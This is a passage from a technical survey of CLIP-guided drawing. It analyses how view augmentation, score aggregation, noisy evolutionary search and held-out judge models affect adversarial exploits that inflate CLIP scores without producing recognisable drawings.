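The weights w₁ to w_N can't be negative and must add up to 1. When γ is very large, unequal weights are penalized so heavily that the result is the mean. When γ is close to 0, all the weight goes to the lowest score. For two views that score 0.30 and 0.20, γ = 1 gives them weights of 45% and 55%, γ = 0.2 gives 25% and 75%, and at 0.1 or below the lower score gets all the weight.

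Wang and colleagues used intermediate settings to attack image classifiers, and report average improvements of between 9% and 35% over attacks that weight everything equally. For drawings this is a mixed result, because extra weight on the worst views makes whatever the search finds hold up across more views, whether it is an exploit or a recognizable drawing. Wang and colleagues also warn that the pure minimum is unstable, because all the weight falls on one member at a time.

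Taking the minimum also favors drawings in which every crop contains the subject. Suppose a drawing of one large cat scores 0.30 on most views but 0.18 on the 10% that miss the cat, while a page covered in small cats scores 0.26 on every view. The table compares these two drawings and the earlier narrow and broad exploits under three ways of combining eight views. For the exploits, it assumes that the views would otherwise all score the same.

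| | Mean | Second-lowest of 8 | Lowest of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the narrow exploit (0.20 on 5% of views) | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gain from the broad exploit (0.05 on 90% of views) | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.022 |
| Average score of one large cat | 0.288 | 0.278 | 0.232 |
| Average score of small cats everywhere | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.260 |

Taking the minimum score across views eliminates the narrow exploit and halves the value of the broad one, but it also ranks the page of small cats above the single large cat. Taking the second-lowest score avoids that mistake but leaves the broad exploit almost intact. No rule based only on these scores can distinguish a broad exploit from a genuine feature that also appears in 90% of views, such as a tail near the edge of the page.

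Scoring a drawing by its minimum across views becomes harsher as views are added. With 64 views, at least one misses the large cat in 99.9% of steps, so the cat's minimum score falls to about 0.18, while its mean stays at 0.288. A fixed low quantile, such as the 25th percentile, does not drift as views are added.

Using the minimum also loses most of the noise reduction. Its gradient comes from a single view, so with the illustrative numbers the ratio of shared to view-specific gradient falls from 0.28 back to about 0.1. The program still has to score all eight views to find the lowest.

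Rules based on rank can also look safer than they are. Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined predictions by taking the median or the k-th highest after some rescaling, so that no single outlier could decide the result. Zhang and colleagues found that this rule mostly made the gradients hard to follow. When they replaced it with a plain mean, searched for adversarial images and then restored the original rule, many of the images still fooled the classifier. The rule combined predictions from a network's layers rather than from different views, but a low quantile of CLIP scores could have the same weakness. Searching with the mean and scoring the resulting drawings with the quantile would test this. If unrecognisable drawings still score well, the quantile has made exploits harder to find without making them score badly.

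## Noisy scores in evolutionary search

In a gradient-based search, the random views add noise to the direction of each step. A gradient-free search uses only the scores, so the views add noise to the comparison between drawings, and a drawing can rank higher merely because its random crops happened to suit it.

### Tian and Ha's triangles

For text prompts, Tian and Ha usually use 50 triangles, which means 500 numbers to adjust, and run the search for 2,000 steps. The number of triangles is an upper limit, because the search can make unwanted ones transparent. Adding more triangles doesn't always help. With 200, a long prompt about Google's headquarters gave a better picture, but "a picture of Tokyo" gave a poor one.

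The search algorithm is PGPE, short for policy gradients with parameter-based exploration. It keeps a current list of numbers, θ, and a spread for each number that sets how far it experiments. One step goes as follows:

1. PGPE draws random changes d₁ to d_M, each of which alters all 500 numbers a little.
2. For every change it renders and scores two candidates, θ + d and its mirror image θ − d.
3. It estimates the best direction by weighting each change by how much better it did than its mirror image:

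 g = (1/M) × [d₁ × (F(θ + d₁) − F(θ − d₁))/2 + … + d_M × (F(θ + d_M) − F(θ − d_M))/2]

4. An optimizer called ClipUp moves θ in that direction.
5. PGPE widens or narrows the spreads, depending on whether larger or smaller changes scored better.

F is the fitness, the evolutionary term for the score that the search is meant to raise, which here is the augmented CLIP score. ClipUp uses only the direction of g. It adds a step of fixed size in that direction to a decaying total of earlier steps, and caps the length of that total. Ignoring the length of g suits CLIP, whose scores differ by only hundredths, but it also means that the search keeps taking full-sized steps when g is mostly noise.

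PGPE is much more efficient than the older method of mutating a picture and mostly keeping the changes that help. When Tian and Ha copied the "Mona Lisa" with 50 triangles, PGPE reached a fitness of 99.62% after 10,000 steps, while the older method reached 97.23%. The older method still scored lower than PGPE after running for 56 times as many steps.

Tian and Ha describe three choices that made the system work reasonably well. They average the fitness over random crops of the canvas to prevent overfitting and stabilize the search. They place the triangles on a background of random noise instead of white paper. They also cap the opacity of every triangle at 0.1 so the front triangles can't hide the ones behind.

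The opacity cap means a single triangle can move a pixel at most a tenth of the way towards the triangle's colour. Ten overlapping triangles at maximum opacity cover 65% of what lies beneath them, and it takes 22 to cover 90%. One thin triangle therefore can't make a sharp, high-contrast mark, which should make fine texture harder to produce. Tian and Ha give only the other reason for the cap, however. The noise background should also make it harder for the search to use blank areas in an exploit, because their pixels are random.

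Tian and Ha report no runs without these safeguards, so we can't tell from their results how much any of the three contributes. They also don't give the number of crops or the number of candidates per step.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose a search scores 50 equally good candidates on random views and keeps the one with the highest score. Assume, for illustration, that each candidate's score varies from view to view with a standard deviation of 0.03. Averaging over 8 independent views reduces the standard deviation to 0.03/√8, or about 0.0106. If the errors are roughly normal, the expected highest average among the 50 is 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, which makes the winner's score about 0.024 too high.

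With 64 views, the standard deviation falls to 0.00375 and the inflation to about 0.008. The table gives the inflation for other numbers of equally good candidates, under the same assumption.

| Candidates | 1 view each | 8 views each | 64 views each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.046 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| 50 | 0.067 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 0.097 | 0.034 | 0.012 |

The inflation of the highest score grows slowly but without limit as the number of candidates increases. A run that scores 50 candidates at each of 2,000 steps produces 100,000 scores. If all the candidates were equally good and each were scored on 8 views, the highest score would be nearly 0.05 too high, which is a large error on CLIP's narrow scale. A program that saves the highest-scoring drawing of the whole run therefore saves one of the drawings whose scores were raised most by noise.

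Noise also hides real improvements. If one candidate's true score is 0.01 higher than the other 49, which are all equal, it gets the top score only about 12% of the time with 8 views and about 65% with 64.

How much this matters depends on how the algorithm uses the scores, and keeping only the winner is the worst case. Averaging the better half of 50 candidates, with equal weights, would cut the inflation at 8 views from 0.024 to about 0.008. PGPE uses every score, and a lucky score is as likely to belong to θ + d as to θ − d, so the errors in g average out to zero over many changes. They still make each step less accurate. If a change is truly 0.004 better than its mirror image and each candidate gets its own 8 views, the worse one scores higher 39% of the time.

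### Four remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to use more views of every candidate, but this multiplies the computation needed for the whole search. With 50 candidates and 2,000 steps, CLIP has to process 800,000 images at 8 views per candidate and 6.4 million at 64.

If all the candidates in a generation (one round of scoring) share the same 8 views, noise that affects them all equally doesn't change their ranking. For example, a crop that cuts off the edge of the page may lower every candidate's score. A large common share of noise is plausible because the candidates in one generation are variations on a single drawing. Suppose 90% of the variance between views is common to all of them. The inflation among 50 equal candidates then falls from 0.024 to about 0.0075, the same reduction as using ten times as many views. In the PGPE example, the worse of the two mirror images scores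 higher 20% of the time instead of 39%.

Sharing views among candidates needs no extra scoring. PyTorch alters every image in a batch identically. This was a problem when the batch held copies of one render, but it helps here because the program can put all the candidates in one batch and alter the whole batch once for each view.

The idea of applying the same disturbances to every individual in a generation is older than CLIP. Jin and Branke (2005) included it in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, their survey of ways to cope with unreliable fitness. Its proponents combined it with Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the disturbances evenly over their range. For eight crops, this could mean dividing the possible horizontal and vertical positions into eight bands each and placing the crops so that every band contains exactly one.

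**New views in each generation.** Shared views still favour candidates that happen to suit those crops, and keeping the same views for the whole run would let the search overfit them. *Evolving Three Dimension (3D) Abstract Art* (Tian, 2023) uses this effect deliberately. Its search places triangles in a cube and averages the CLIP score over four fixed cameras. In one example, two of the cameras had the prompt "Walt Disney World" and the other two had "an annoyed cat". Because each feature only had to work from its own camera, the search could find a single sculpture that matched the right prompt from each view.

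Sampling new crops for each generation takes almost no computation. But it means scores from different generations are not directly comparable, since the same drawing may score higher on one generation's crops than on another's.

An algorithm that carries its best drawings forward can score them again on the new views, alongside their offspring. Otherwise, a drawing that scored high by luck keeps that score, and new drawings have to beat it. If the score is 0.02 too high, an equally good new drawing scored on 8 views will match it only 3% of the time, and a drawing that is truly 0.01 better only 17% of the time. Re-scoring 10 survivors in a generation of 50 new candidates adds 20% to the compute. For an algorithm with one parent and one offspring, it doubles the compute. PGPE needs no re-scoring because it makes new candidates at every step and carries no old scores forward.

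Re-scoring can also do harm. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) studies a simple search on a standard test problem, in which the score of a string of n bits is the number of 1s before the first 0. The search flips bits at random and keeps the new string if it scores at least as well as the old one. Noise sometimes flips a bit in the copy being scored, much as a view is an altered copy of a render. Earlier work had shown that with re-scoring at every step, the search is efficient only if noise becomes rarer almost as fast as 1/n² as n grows. Antipov and Doerr proved that without re-scoring, the search can tolerate a constant rate of noise and still finish in time proportional to n², as it does without noise.

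They explain that each re-scoring gives a good parent another chance to get an unlucky score and lose its place to something worse. A false high score does less damage, because the search can overcome it by finding a string that really is that good. This works when mutations change the score by more than the noise does. That may be true early in a drawing run, when moving one shape can change the score a lot. Late in the run, most mutations may change the score by a few thousandths and the noise by about 0.01, so a false high score could then block progress for a long time.

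Scoring the finished drawing on new views not used in the search removes the selection bias from the reported score. With 64 views, for example, this takes 64 encoder passes. If the program instead re-scores five finalists and picks the best, some bias returns, about 0.004 if the five are equally good, so the reported score should come from a third set of views. New views can expose a drawing that scored well because of lucky crops, but a drawing that fools CLIP across a broad range of views will score just as well on them as it did during the search.

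Jin and Branke list other ways to save effort. A search can use more samples in later generations, or concentrate them on candidates that are close to being selected. It can also accept an offspring only if its score beats its parent's by a set margin, which screens out small lucky gains but also small real ones. Larger populations also have an averaging effect, because a good region of the search space gets many similar candidates whose errors partly cancel. Studies disagree about whether a fixed number of evaluations is better used on more candidates or on more samples of each, and the answer seems to depend on the algorithm.

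### Noise that stops a search from cheating

Jin and Branke distinguish several problems that are easy to confuse in CLIP-guided drawing. Two of them are noise, where the measurement is unreliable, and the search for robust designs, where the measurement is exact but the design must still work after small disturbances, such as manufacturing errors. Augmentation belongs with robust design because CLIP always gives the same view the same score and the programmer chooses the disturbances. Averaging scores over these disturbances can therefore change which drawing is best, as well as make the score less precise.

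The fitness may also be only an approximation of the real goal. Jin and Branke give the example of art, where a person should judge each result but soon gets tired, so the search has to use a model of the person's opinions instead. Such a model's error is systematic, so sampling the model again can't reduce it. Jin and Branke recommend using the true fitness function alongside the model, which for drawings means asking people.

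Evolutionary robotics provides the closest precedent for using random variation against exploits. Testing thousands of robot controllers on real hardware takes too long, so researchers evolve them in simulation, where the controllers can come to depend on the simulator's flaws. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved neural networks to steer a simulated Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, then loaded them onto the real one. For each of two tasks, they ran the evolution five times at each of three noise levels: none, the level measured on the real robot, and twice that level.

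In simulation with no noise, one controller learned to circle the room by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it drifted off course and hit things. Doubling the noise led to a different exploit, in which a controller meant to drive towards a lamp needed random jolts to push both of its light sensors over a threshold at once. On the real robot, which had less noise, it mostly jittered on the spot.

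The three researchers marked each real robot out of 10 for how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. For avoiding obstacles, the averages were 6.2 with no noise, 8 with realistic noise and 6.8 with double noise. For seeking light, they were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. These are subjective marks on five runs each, but realistic noise scored highest in both tasks.

*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) describes a method for evolving robot controllers in simulation. The designer decides which features of the simulation the controller may rely on, and varies everything else at random from one trial to the next. Each controller's fitness is its average score over several trials, so one that depends on an arbitrary feature will score well on some trials and badly on others. The features that reflect reality also vary, but only slightly, so that controllers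 evolve to tolerate small errors in the model.

Jakobi tested the method on a task in which the robot had to remember which side a light had shone from and turn that way at a T-junction. The simulation modelled only a straight corridor accurately. The simulated sensor readings at the junction were arbitrary, so Jakobi randomised them. Controllers that did reliably well in this crude simulation also worked robustly on the real robot.

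Augmentation follows the same plan. It treats pixel alignment and exact position as arbitrary features, and the recognisable subject as the feature the search may rely on. But Jakobi warns that the hardest part is finding the arbitrary features. A robot simulator has a few hundred lines of code to inspect, while CLIP's weaknesses are spread through a trained network and nobody has a full list of them. Random crops stop the search from relying on exact position, but they don't guard against a flaw that is present in every crop.

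Jakobi also explains why adding noise everywhere isn't enough, since a search can come to exploit noise that is always there. This could happen with Tian and Ha's background. Their search always scores triangles over random speckle, so a drawing might come to use the speckle as texture, and CLIP might then score it differently on a plain background. Scoring the finished drawings on a plain background would be an easy check, but Tian and Ha don't report one.

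### Does gradient-free search find fewer texture exploits?

A fair test would use the same shapes, views and computing budget for both kinds of search, and have a held-out judge evaluate the results. Each published comparison differs from this test in some important way.

Tian and Ha come closest with a gradient-based version of their system, which uses a differentiable renderer and keeps the same three safeguards. In the image-copying test, which the evolved picture narrowly won, the gradient-based picture tended to contain textures absent from the target, especially in the background. Fitness in that test was based on the pixel-by-pixel difference from the target, so the extra texture lowered it and was not an exploit.

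Tian and Ha also compared the evolved and gradient-based versions on text prompts with CLIP as the scorer, but they judged the results only by eye. Both versions produced pictures that fitted the prompts, and the evolved ones had clearer boundaries between shapes. Tian and Ha say their gradient-based version works only reasonably well and that doing it well would need a separate study. Tian's later work in three dimensions does not use gradients, even though its renderer can estimate them.

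The difference is larger for the images that Freiberger and colleagues made to fool CLIP, where the gradient search scored far higher than the evolutionary one. But the gradient search could set each of 338,688 pixel values freely, while the evolutionary search adjusted 7,056 numbers that a decoder turned into an image. The decoder may have ruled out many fine patterns regardless of the search method. The evolutionary search also had to score far more candidates, about 31 per round and some 558,000 in all. *FoCLIP* (2025) reproduced both kinds of image and noted noise-like artefacts in those made by gradient descent, but its comparison has the same difference in search space.

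Gradient-free search does find some exploits. Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms*, searched over the random input an image generator starts from. After 15 steps with 16 candidates each, the best evolutionary method reached a CLIP score of 38.8 on their scale, compared with 26.2 for a gradient-based method that worked on one candidate at a time. They expect gradient-based methods to do better over longer runs, so a short evolutionary search may avoid some exploits only because it stops before reaching them.

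In another test, Jajal and colleagues rewarded images for having a small file size. PGPE, the algorithm behind Tian and Ha's triangles, did best by a wide margin when it searched over rotations of the starting noise. Its smallest files averaged 18.3 kilobytes, against 66.9 for random search. Many of its images were small because they left out important parts of what the prompt asked for. Rewarding small files favours plain images, so this exploit required no fine texture.

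## How much augmentation helps

Without augmentation, neither people nor other models can match CLIPDraw's drawings to their prompts. With augmentation, another model can often pick the right prompt out of a hundred. The size of the benefit depends heavily on which model judges the drawings, and evidence on how many augmented views a program needs is limited.

### CLIPDraw with augmentation switched off

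In the 2021 version of their paper, Frans and colleagues compared drawings made with and without augmentation, but only by eye. They found that those made without it scored well during the search but were "nonsense when viewed by humans".

For the 2022 version, Frans and colleagues added a quantitative test, running each of seven prompts from 10 random starts. They used CLIPDraw's usual settings: 256 strokes, 250 steps and, in the augmented runs, eight views per step. They scored every finished drawing on 64 new views and averaged the results.

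| Prompt | With augmentation | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drawing of a cat | 0.376 | 0.240 | 0.136 |
| A painting of a sunset | 0.390 | 0.325 | 0.065 |
| Underwater | 0.413 | 0.247 | 0.166 |
| Sheep wearing a top hat | 0.434 | 0.215 | 0.219 |
| A 3D rendering of a temple | 0.467 | 0.240 | 0.227 |
| Watercolour of a firetruck | 0.507 | 0.233 | 0.274 |
| Third Eye | 0.436 | 0.251 | 0.185 |
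| Average | 0.432 | 0.250 | 0.182 |

These gaps are too large to be due to luck with the random starts. The standard deviation between starts was never more than 0.015, and even the smallest gap, for the sunset, is over four times that. The sunset may have lost the least because it consists mostly of broad areas of colour, which survive cropping.

However, the test favours the augmented runs. It measures the average score over random views, which those runs optimised, while the other runs optimised the score of the undistorted render. Because the 64 views were new, the table does show that the augmented drawings aren't fitted to a few particular crops. It also shows that the unaugmented drawings don't keep a high score when tilted or cropped. But it can't show that the augmented drawings are recognisable, since an exploit that works in most views would score as well as a recognisable drawing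 of a cat.

The table would be easier to interpret with two more columns. The score of each undistorted render would show how far the unaugmented drawings' scores fell, and the score of the random starting curves would show whether 0.25 is any improvement over the starting point.

The augmented scores are also higher than a faithful picture would normally get. In tests by Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, famous paintings scored at most 0.33 with their own titles, while the firetrucks here averaged 0.51. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different versions of CLIP, but it suggests that the augmented search also raised its CLIP scores in ways other than drawing the subject well.

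The original table has another column for a program that adjusts pixels instead of strokes, with augmentation on. Five of its seven entries are identical (0.385 ± 0.009), and the entry for the sheep repeats CLIPDraw's figure. This looks like a copying error, so the column is not reliable evidence of what strokes add to augmentation. Frans and colleagues judged by eye that the pixel images had interesting textures but no coherent arrangement of shapes.

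### A test with other models as judges

Ganz and Elad reran CLIPDraw to see whether CLIPAG, their version of CLIP with extra training on adversarially altered images, would produce better drawings than ordinary CLIP. They ran both models with and without augmentation, so their experiment is also a much better test of augmentation.

They asked ChatGPT for 100 prompts similar to those in the CLIPDraw paper and made a drawing for each prompt under each of the four conditions. They then evaluated the drawings with two held-out judges, CLIP-type models that took no part in the search. One was a ConvNeXt (a convolutional network) and the other was ViT-H/14 (a large vision transformer). For each drawing, each judge picked the best match from the 100 prompts. R-precision is the share of drawings for which a judge picks the true prompt, and guessing would give 1%.

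| Scorer in the search | Augmentation | R-precision (ConvNeXt) | R-precision (ViT-H/14) | Similarity × 100 (ConvNeXt) | Similarity × 100 (ViT-H/14) | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | No | 2% | 1% | 27.1 | 18.1 | 3.70 |
| CLIPAG | No | 19% | 32% | 32.1 | 26.3 | 3.98 |
| Ordinary CLIP | Yes | 31% | 70% | 35.4 | 31.6 | 4.14 |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 52% | 72% | 36.0 | 32.0 | 4.31 |

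**Curves alone gave no protection.** With ordinary CLIP and no augmentation, both judges did about as well as guessing. Frans and colleagues had hoped that drawing with curves would push the search towards shapes and outlines, but the search could evidently still exploit CLIP. Adding augmentation raised R-precision to 31% with one judge and 70% with the other. With 100 drawings, each figure has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the improvement is far too large to be chance.

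**Augmentation alone beat the fine-tuned scorer, CLIPAG, alone.** The gap is a clear 38 points on ViT-H/14, but the 12 points on ConvNeXt are borderline for samples of this size. If anything, the comparison favoured CLIPAG. According to their supplementary material, Ganz and Elad fine-tuned it from a model trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned images. Both judges were also trained on LAION, while CLIPDraw's usual scorer is OpenAI's, so CLIPAG may agree with the judges partly because of shared training data.

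The same confound makes it harder to say how much CLIPAG adds to augmentation. The improvement was 21 points on one judge and 2 on the other, and some of the 21 may come from training on LAION rather than from the adversarial training. A run with an ordinary LAION-trained scorer would separate the two. The confound doesn't affect the measured benefit of augmentation, because each pair of runs with and without it used the same scorer. Augmentation added 33 and 40 points with CLIPAG, so it is still worth using with a hardened scorer.

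The two judges gave very different results on the same augmented drawings from ordinary CLIP. ConvNeXt identified 31% of them and ViT-H/14 identified 70%. ViT-H/14 may simply be better at recognising rough drawings, in which case 70% is closer to what a person would manage. But it is also a vision transformer, like CLIPDraw's scorer, so the same exploits may work on both, which would make 31% the more trustworthy figure. Testing both judges on 100 drawings made by people would help to settle this. If ConvNeXt identified only 40% of those, 31% would be a fairly good result for CLIPDraw.

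R-precision is a better measure than average similarity, which means little without the same model's similarities for wrong prompts. ConvNeXt gave the unaugmented drawings a seemingly respectable average similarity of 0.271 but matched only 2% of them to the right prompt. It also gave higher similarities than ViT-H/14 in every row of the table but usually identified fewer drawings.

The aesthetic score comes from a model trained on people's 1-to-10 ratings of images. Augmentation raised the score from 3.70 to 4.14 with ordinary CLIP. This is weak evidence that augmentation helps, because the rating model is built on CLIP.

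### Why the scorer can't grade its own work

Testing a drawing on new views can show whether it depends on particular crops, but not whether it depends on a particular model. Experiments with three-dimensional objects show how much these two checks differ.

In *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields*, Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues (2021) used CLIP to guide the design of 3D objects. At each step, their program renders an object from a random direction and adjusts it to match the caption. They made objects with each of three scoring models and evaluated the results with all three, using 153 captions of photographs. They evaluated the objects from a camera height that the search had never used. The figures are R-precision in per cent.

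| Scorer in the search | Judge: CLIP B/32 | Judge: CLIP B/16 | Judge: LiT B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 | 86.6 (own) | 74.2 | 42.8 |
| CLIP B/16 | 59.8 | 93.5 (own) | 35.6 |
| LiT B/32 | 59.5 | 66.7 | 88.9 (own) |
| None (real photographs) | 77.1 | 79.1 | 75.2 |

Each model identified objects optimized for its own score more often than real photographs, while every other model identified those objects less often than the photographs. Scoring the objects from an unfamiliar camera angle didn't remove this bias. The 0.43 average for augmented CLIPDraw drawings is like the "own" entries, because the model that guided the drawings also scored the new views.

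Some judges in the table are more independent than others. CLIP B/32 and B/16 were trained on the same images, while LiT was trained on a separate collection of 3.6 billion. Objects made with CLIP B/16 scored 59.8% with CLIP B/32 but only 35.6% with LiT. LiT isn't much stricter in general, since it identified the real photographs almost as often as the CLIP models did. So a good part of those objects' score with CLIP B/32 probably came from something that only CLIP models detect.

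Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with their image generator, which uses augmentation. They tested it on 30,000 captions, with 100 candidate captions for each image. CLIP picked the right caption for 96% to 98% of the generated images and 83% of real photographs. An older retrieval model picked it for 64% to 66% of the generated images and 69% of the photographs. Image generators that other researchers had trained against the older model showed the reverse. For two of them, the older model picked the right caption for 83% and 92% of images, while CLIP did so for only about 66% and 65%.

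CLIP identified 92% of the images from BigSleep, an earlier program that also searches an image generator with CLIP, while the older model identified 29%. Judged by CLIP alone, BigSleep looks only slightly worse than the program by Liu and colleagues, but the older model identified less than half as many of BigSleep's images as of theirs.

A judge can also stop being independent of the method partway through a study. *CLIP-Mesh* (Khalid, Xie and colleagues, 2022) designed 3D objects with CLIP B/16 as the scorer and added improvements one at a time. The last was a second model that predicts a CLIP image vector from a caption. It raised R-precision by 15 points on CLIP B/32, by 4 on the larger CLIP L/14, and not at all on B/16. The second model was trained on vectors from B/32, which probably explains most of the 15-point gain.

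Stroke drawings may get a similar but smaller advantage when the judge is related to the model that scored them during the search. *VectorFusion* (2022) tested CLIPDraw with its default settings, including augmentation, on 128 prompts with 64 strokes each. OpenAI's CLIP L/14 identified 85% of the drawings, and OpenCLIP H/14, which was trained on other data, identified 77%. For images from Stable Diffusion, an ordinary image generator, the two judges identified 67% and 70%. Relative to Stable Diffusion, CLIPDraw did better with the OpenAI judge, which is from the same family as its scorer, but with 128 prompts the difference could partly be chance.

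Both judges still ranked CLIPDraw's drawings above unselected images from Stable Diffusion. *VectorFusion* calls CLIPDraw's scores "artificially high" and describes the drawings as messy. R-precision measures only whether a drawing fits its own prompt better than the other prompts, so a messy drawing can succeed if it has one distinctive feature or contains written words from the prompt. The 70% and 77% are better read as evidence that a drawing contains something related to its prompt than as the share of good drawings.

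### A dog that should become a cat

In 2021, Liu and colleagues also made two demonstrations of what augmentation prevents. They involve only a few pictures, but they show the mechanism more clearly than the averages do.

The first test was an attack on a photograph. It used the fast gradient sign method, introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, which moves every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the score. Applied to the ordinary CLIP score, the attack produced a picture that looked identical to the original and scored much higher. The augmented score resisted the attack, but this is a fairly easy test because the method computes the gradient only once. A harder test would take many steps and average the gradient over random alterations, as Athalye and colleagues did.

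The other demonstration is closer to drawing. Liu and colleagues started with an image generator's input for a picture of a dog, then searched for inputs whose images better matched "A photo of a cat". Maximising the ordinary CLIP score raised the score but only slightly changed the dog's colours, while maximising the augmented score quickly turned the dog into a white cat.

They then checked each result on the other score. The white cat had gained about as much on the ordinary score as the recoloured dog, but the dog hadn't matched the cat's gain on the augmented score. So augmentation didn't reduce the gain in the ordinary score, at least in this case. The unaugmented search missed the cat because it found an exploit close to its starting point.

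The generator was trained on real photographs and was supposed to keep the search to natural-looking images. It did keep the dog recognizable. A good drawing medium can therefore make an exploit look tidy without preventing it, which fits what Ganz and Elad found for strokes.

### Which alterations help

Frans and colleagues reported that the choice of augmentations made no noticeable difference to CLIPDraw. Results are more varied in work on 3D objects, which has the advantage of being evaluated with held-out models.

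Jain and colleagues added parts to their program one by one, making two objects for each of the 153 captions, with CLIP B/16 as the scorer. Random crops raised R-precision from 24.2% to 25.8% on CLIP B/32 and left it at 10.5% on LiT, with margins of error of 2 to 3 points. These crops were mild, cutting a 168-pixel render to 154 pixels and so keeping 84% of its area. The program also already chose a new camera direction at every step, which is itself a strong augmentation. That may be why even the version without crops did far better than guessing, which would give less than 1%.

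Random backgrounds helped much more. The objects in this program are clouds of coloured density, and the search tended to fill the space around them with haze. Jain and colleagues added a reward for transparency, which did not help by itself (R-precision was 23.7% and 7.6%). When they also placed each render in front of random noise, checkerboards or textures, R-precision rose to 44.1% and 26.1%.

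The random backgrounds needed the transparency reward too. Without it, the search filled the scene with opaque material that hid the changing background and made the augmentation irrelevant. In a separate test with LiT as the scorer and random backgrounds throughout, R-precision on CLIP B/32 was 35.3% without any transparency constraint and 62.1% with the best version of the transparency reward.

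Khalid and colleagues got nearly the opposite ranking. Their objects have solid surfaces, so there was no haze to remove. Random backgrounds left R-precision at 47.7% on CLIP B/32 and raised it from 53.5% to 58.8% on CLIP L/14, an increase within the margin of error for 153 objects. Also moving the object around the frame raised R-precision to 60.5% on B/32 and 73.2% on L/14. This contrasts sharply with the result for Jain and colleagues' random crops, although shifts and crops do much the same thing. Those crops could move the picture by only a few pixels, and larger shifts may be needed to disturb an exploit that depends on position.

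These results suggest that an alteration helps when it disturbs something the search is exploiting. Random backgrounds are needed against programs that fill the background with haze, and shifts against those that rely on exact position.

Several other comparisons rest on pictures alone:

- Michel, Bar-On and colleagues (2021), in *Text2Mesh*, added colour and surface detail to existing 3D shapes. For the prompt "Candle made of bark", removing the 2D alterations gave a result completely unrelated to the prompt. Removing only the crops lost the fine detail.
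- *Text2Mesh* uses tight crops that keep a tenth of the image. *CLIP-Actor* (2022) also calls 2D alterations essential but warns that extreme close-ups can come out empty. CLIP then scores a blank picture, and its gradient pushes the search in a random direction.
- Liu and colleagues compared colour changes, shifts, resizing and cutout separately and together, and thought the full set looked best. The scores they print with the pictures use the full set of alterations, so those numbers favour the full set in advance.
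- The partial structure that Fort and Whitaker got when adjusting pixels directly probably came mostly from their 32 views. Without the views and the two extra scorers, they got typical adversarial patterns, and they say the extra scorers help only marginally in their full method. But they don't show the two changes separately.

*Text2Mesh* gives another reason to be careful about judging results by CLIP score. Michel and colleagues printed the score under each variant of the candle. The full method scored highest, but a variant that ignored the candle's shape and worked on a flat sheet instead also scored high.

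### How many views are enough?

There is very little evidence on how much augmentation helps. Michel and colleagues say that rendering more than five camera views per step made no meaningful difference to their results. Because their program samples new views at every step, this agrees with the earlier calculation that fresh views accumulate over a run and that the number per step matters less. But they were decorating a fixed 3D shape, which already rules out many bad pictures. A program that starts from random strokes might need more than five views per step.

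Otherwise, habit and memory limits seem to determine the number of augmented views per step, which ranges from 4 in CLIPDraw++ to 25 for Khalid and colleagues and 32 for Fort and Whitaker. The programs differ in so many other ways that comparing their results can't isolate the effect of the number of views. Ganz and Elad compared no augmentation with CLIPDraw's standard augmentation and tested nothing in between, so their results can't show how much of the benefit one view per step would give.

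The range of views matters as well as their number. When Jain and colleagues limited the camera to one direction, the object looked realistic from that direction and badly formed from the others. Widening the range improved the other sides, and a full circle of directions worked best. For a flat drawing, varying the distortion scale or the minimum crop size would be a similar test.

### The missing measurements

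The largest gap in the evidence is human judgement. Augmentation is said to make drawings recognisable to people, but the comparisons with and without it rely on CLIP-type judges and the researchers' own impressions. The sample pictures leave little doubt that unaugmented CLIPDraw fails, but they don't show what share of the augmented drawings people would identify.

A human study of augmentation's effect wouldn't be hard to run. Michel and colleagues had 57 people rate eight combinations of shape and prompt from 1 to 5, comparing their own program with an adapted version of VQGAN-CLIP. Their program averaged 3.90 for naturalness and the adapted VQGAN-CLIP averaged 2.83. Deliberately mismatched pictures got 1.16, so the raters were evidently paying attention. Their program takes under 25 minutes per shape, so making eight more shapes without augmentation would have taken about three hours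 of computing.

A study could also feasibly measure how the benefit changes with the number of views. Suppose R-precision is 70% with 8 views per step and 80% with 16. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 290 drawings per setting. CLIPDraw takes one to two minutes per drawing, so each setting would take 5 to 10 hours on one graphics processor. With 100 drawings per setting, the number Ganz and Elad used, the study would reliably detect only differences of about 17 percentage points or more.

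Such a study should include two controls that existing ones lack. Augmented runs use several times as many encoder passes, so some unaugmented runs should get extra steps to match. I expect the extra steps to make their exploits stronger, but nobody can confirm this from the present tables. Some augmented runs should also use the same views at every step, to separate the effect of fresh views from the effect of averaging.

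In the *VectorFusion* tests, cutting CLIPDraw from 64 strokes to 16 lowered R-precision from 85% to 59% on CLIP L/14 and from 77% to 48% on OpenCLIP H/14. All these runs used augmentation, so the drop probably reflects how little 16 strokes can depict. Running the 16-stroke version without augmentation would show whether restricting the medium enough can guard against adversarial drawings by itself.

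## Exploits that survive augmentation

An exploit survives augmentation if it still raises the score on most of the augmented views. Written words can survive because they stay legible after some rotation and cropping. Repeated copies of the subject can survive because almost any crop contains at least one. A search can also adjust a set of strokes until they raise the score across the whole range of augmentations, or exploit a property that the augmentations never change, such as colour.

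### Written words

CLIPDraw sometimes writes part of the prompt into the picture. Frans and colleagues point out letters resembling "Yeti" in the top-right corner of "Yeti taking a selfie", and words resembling "third" and "eye" scattered across "Third Eye". The prompt "What do you look like, CLIPDraw?" produced a smiling face followed by something close to "CLIPDRAW". Frans and colleagues picked these drawings to illustrate the behaviour, so the examples don't show how common it is.

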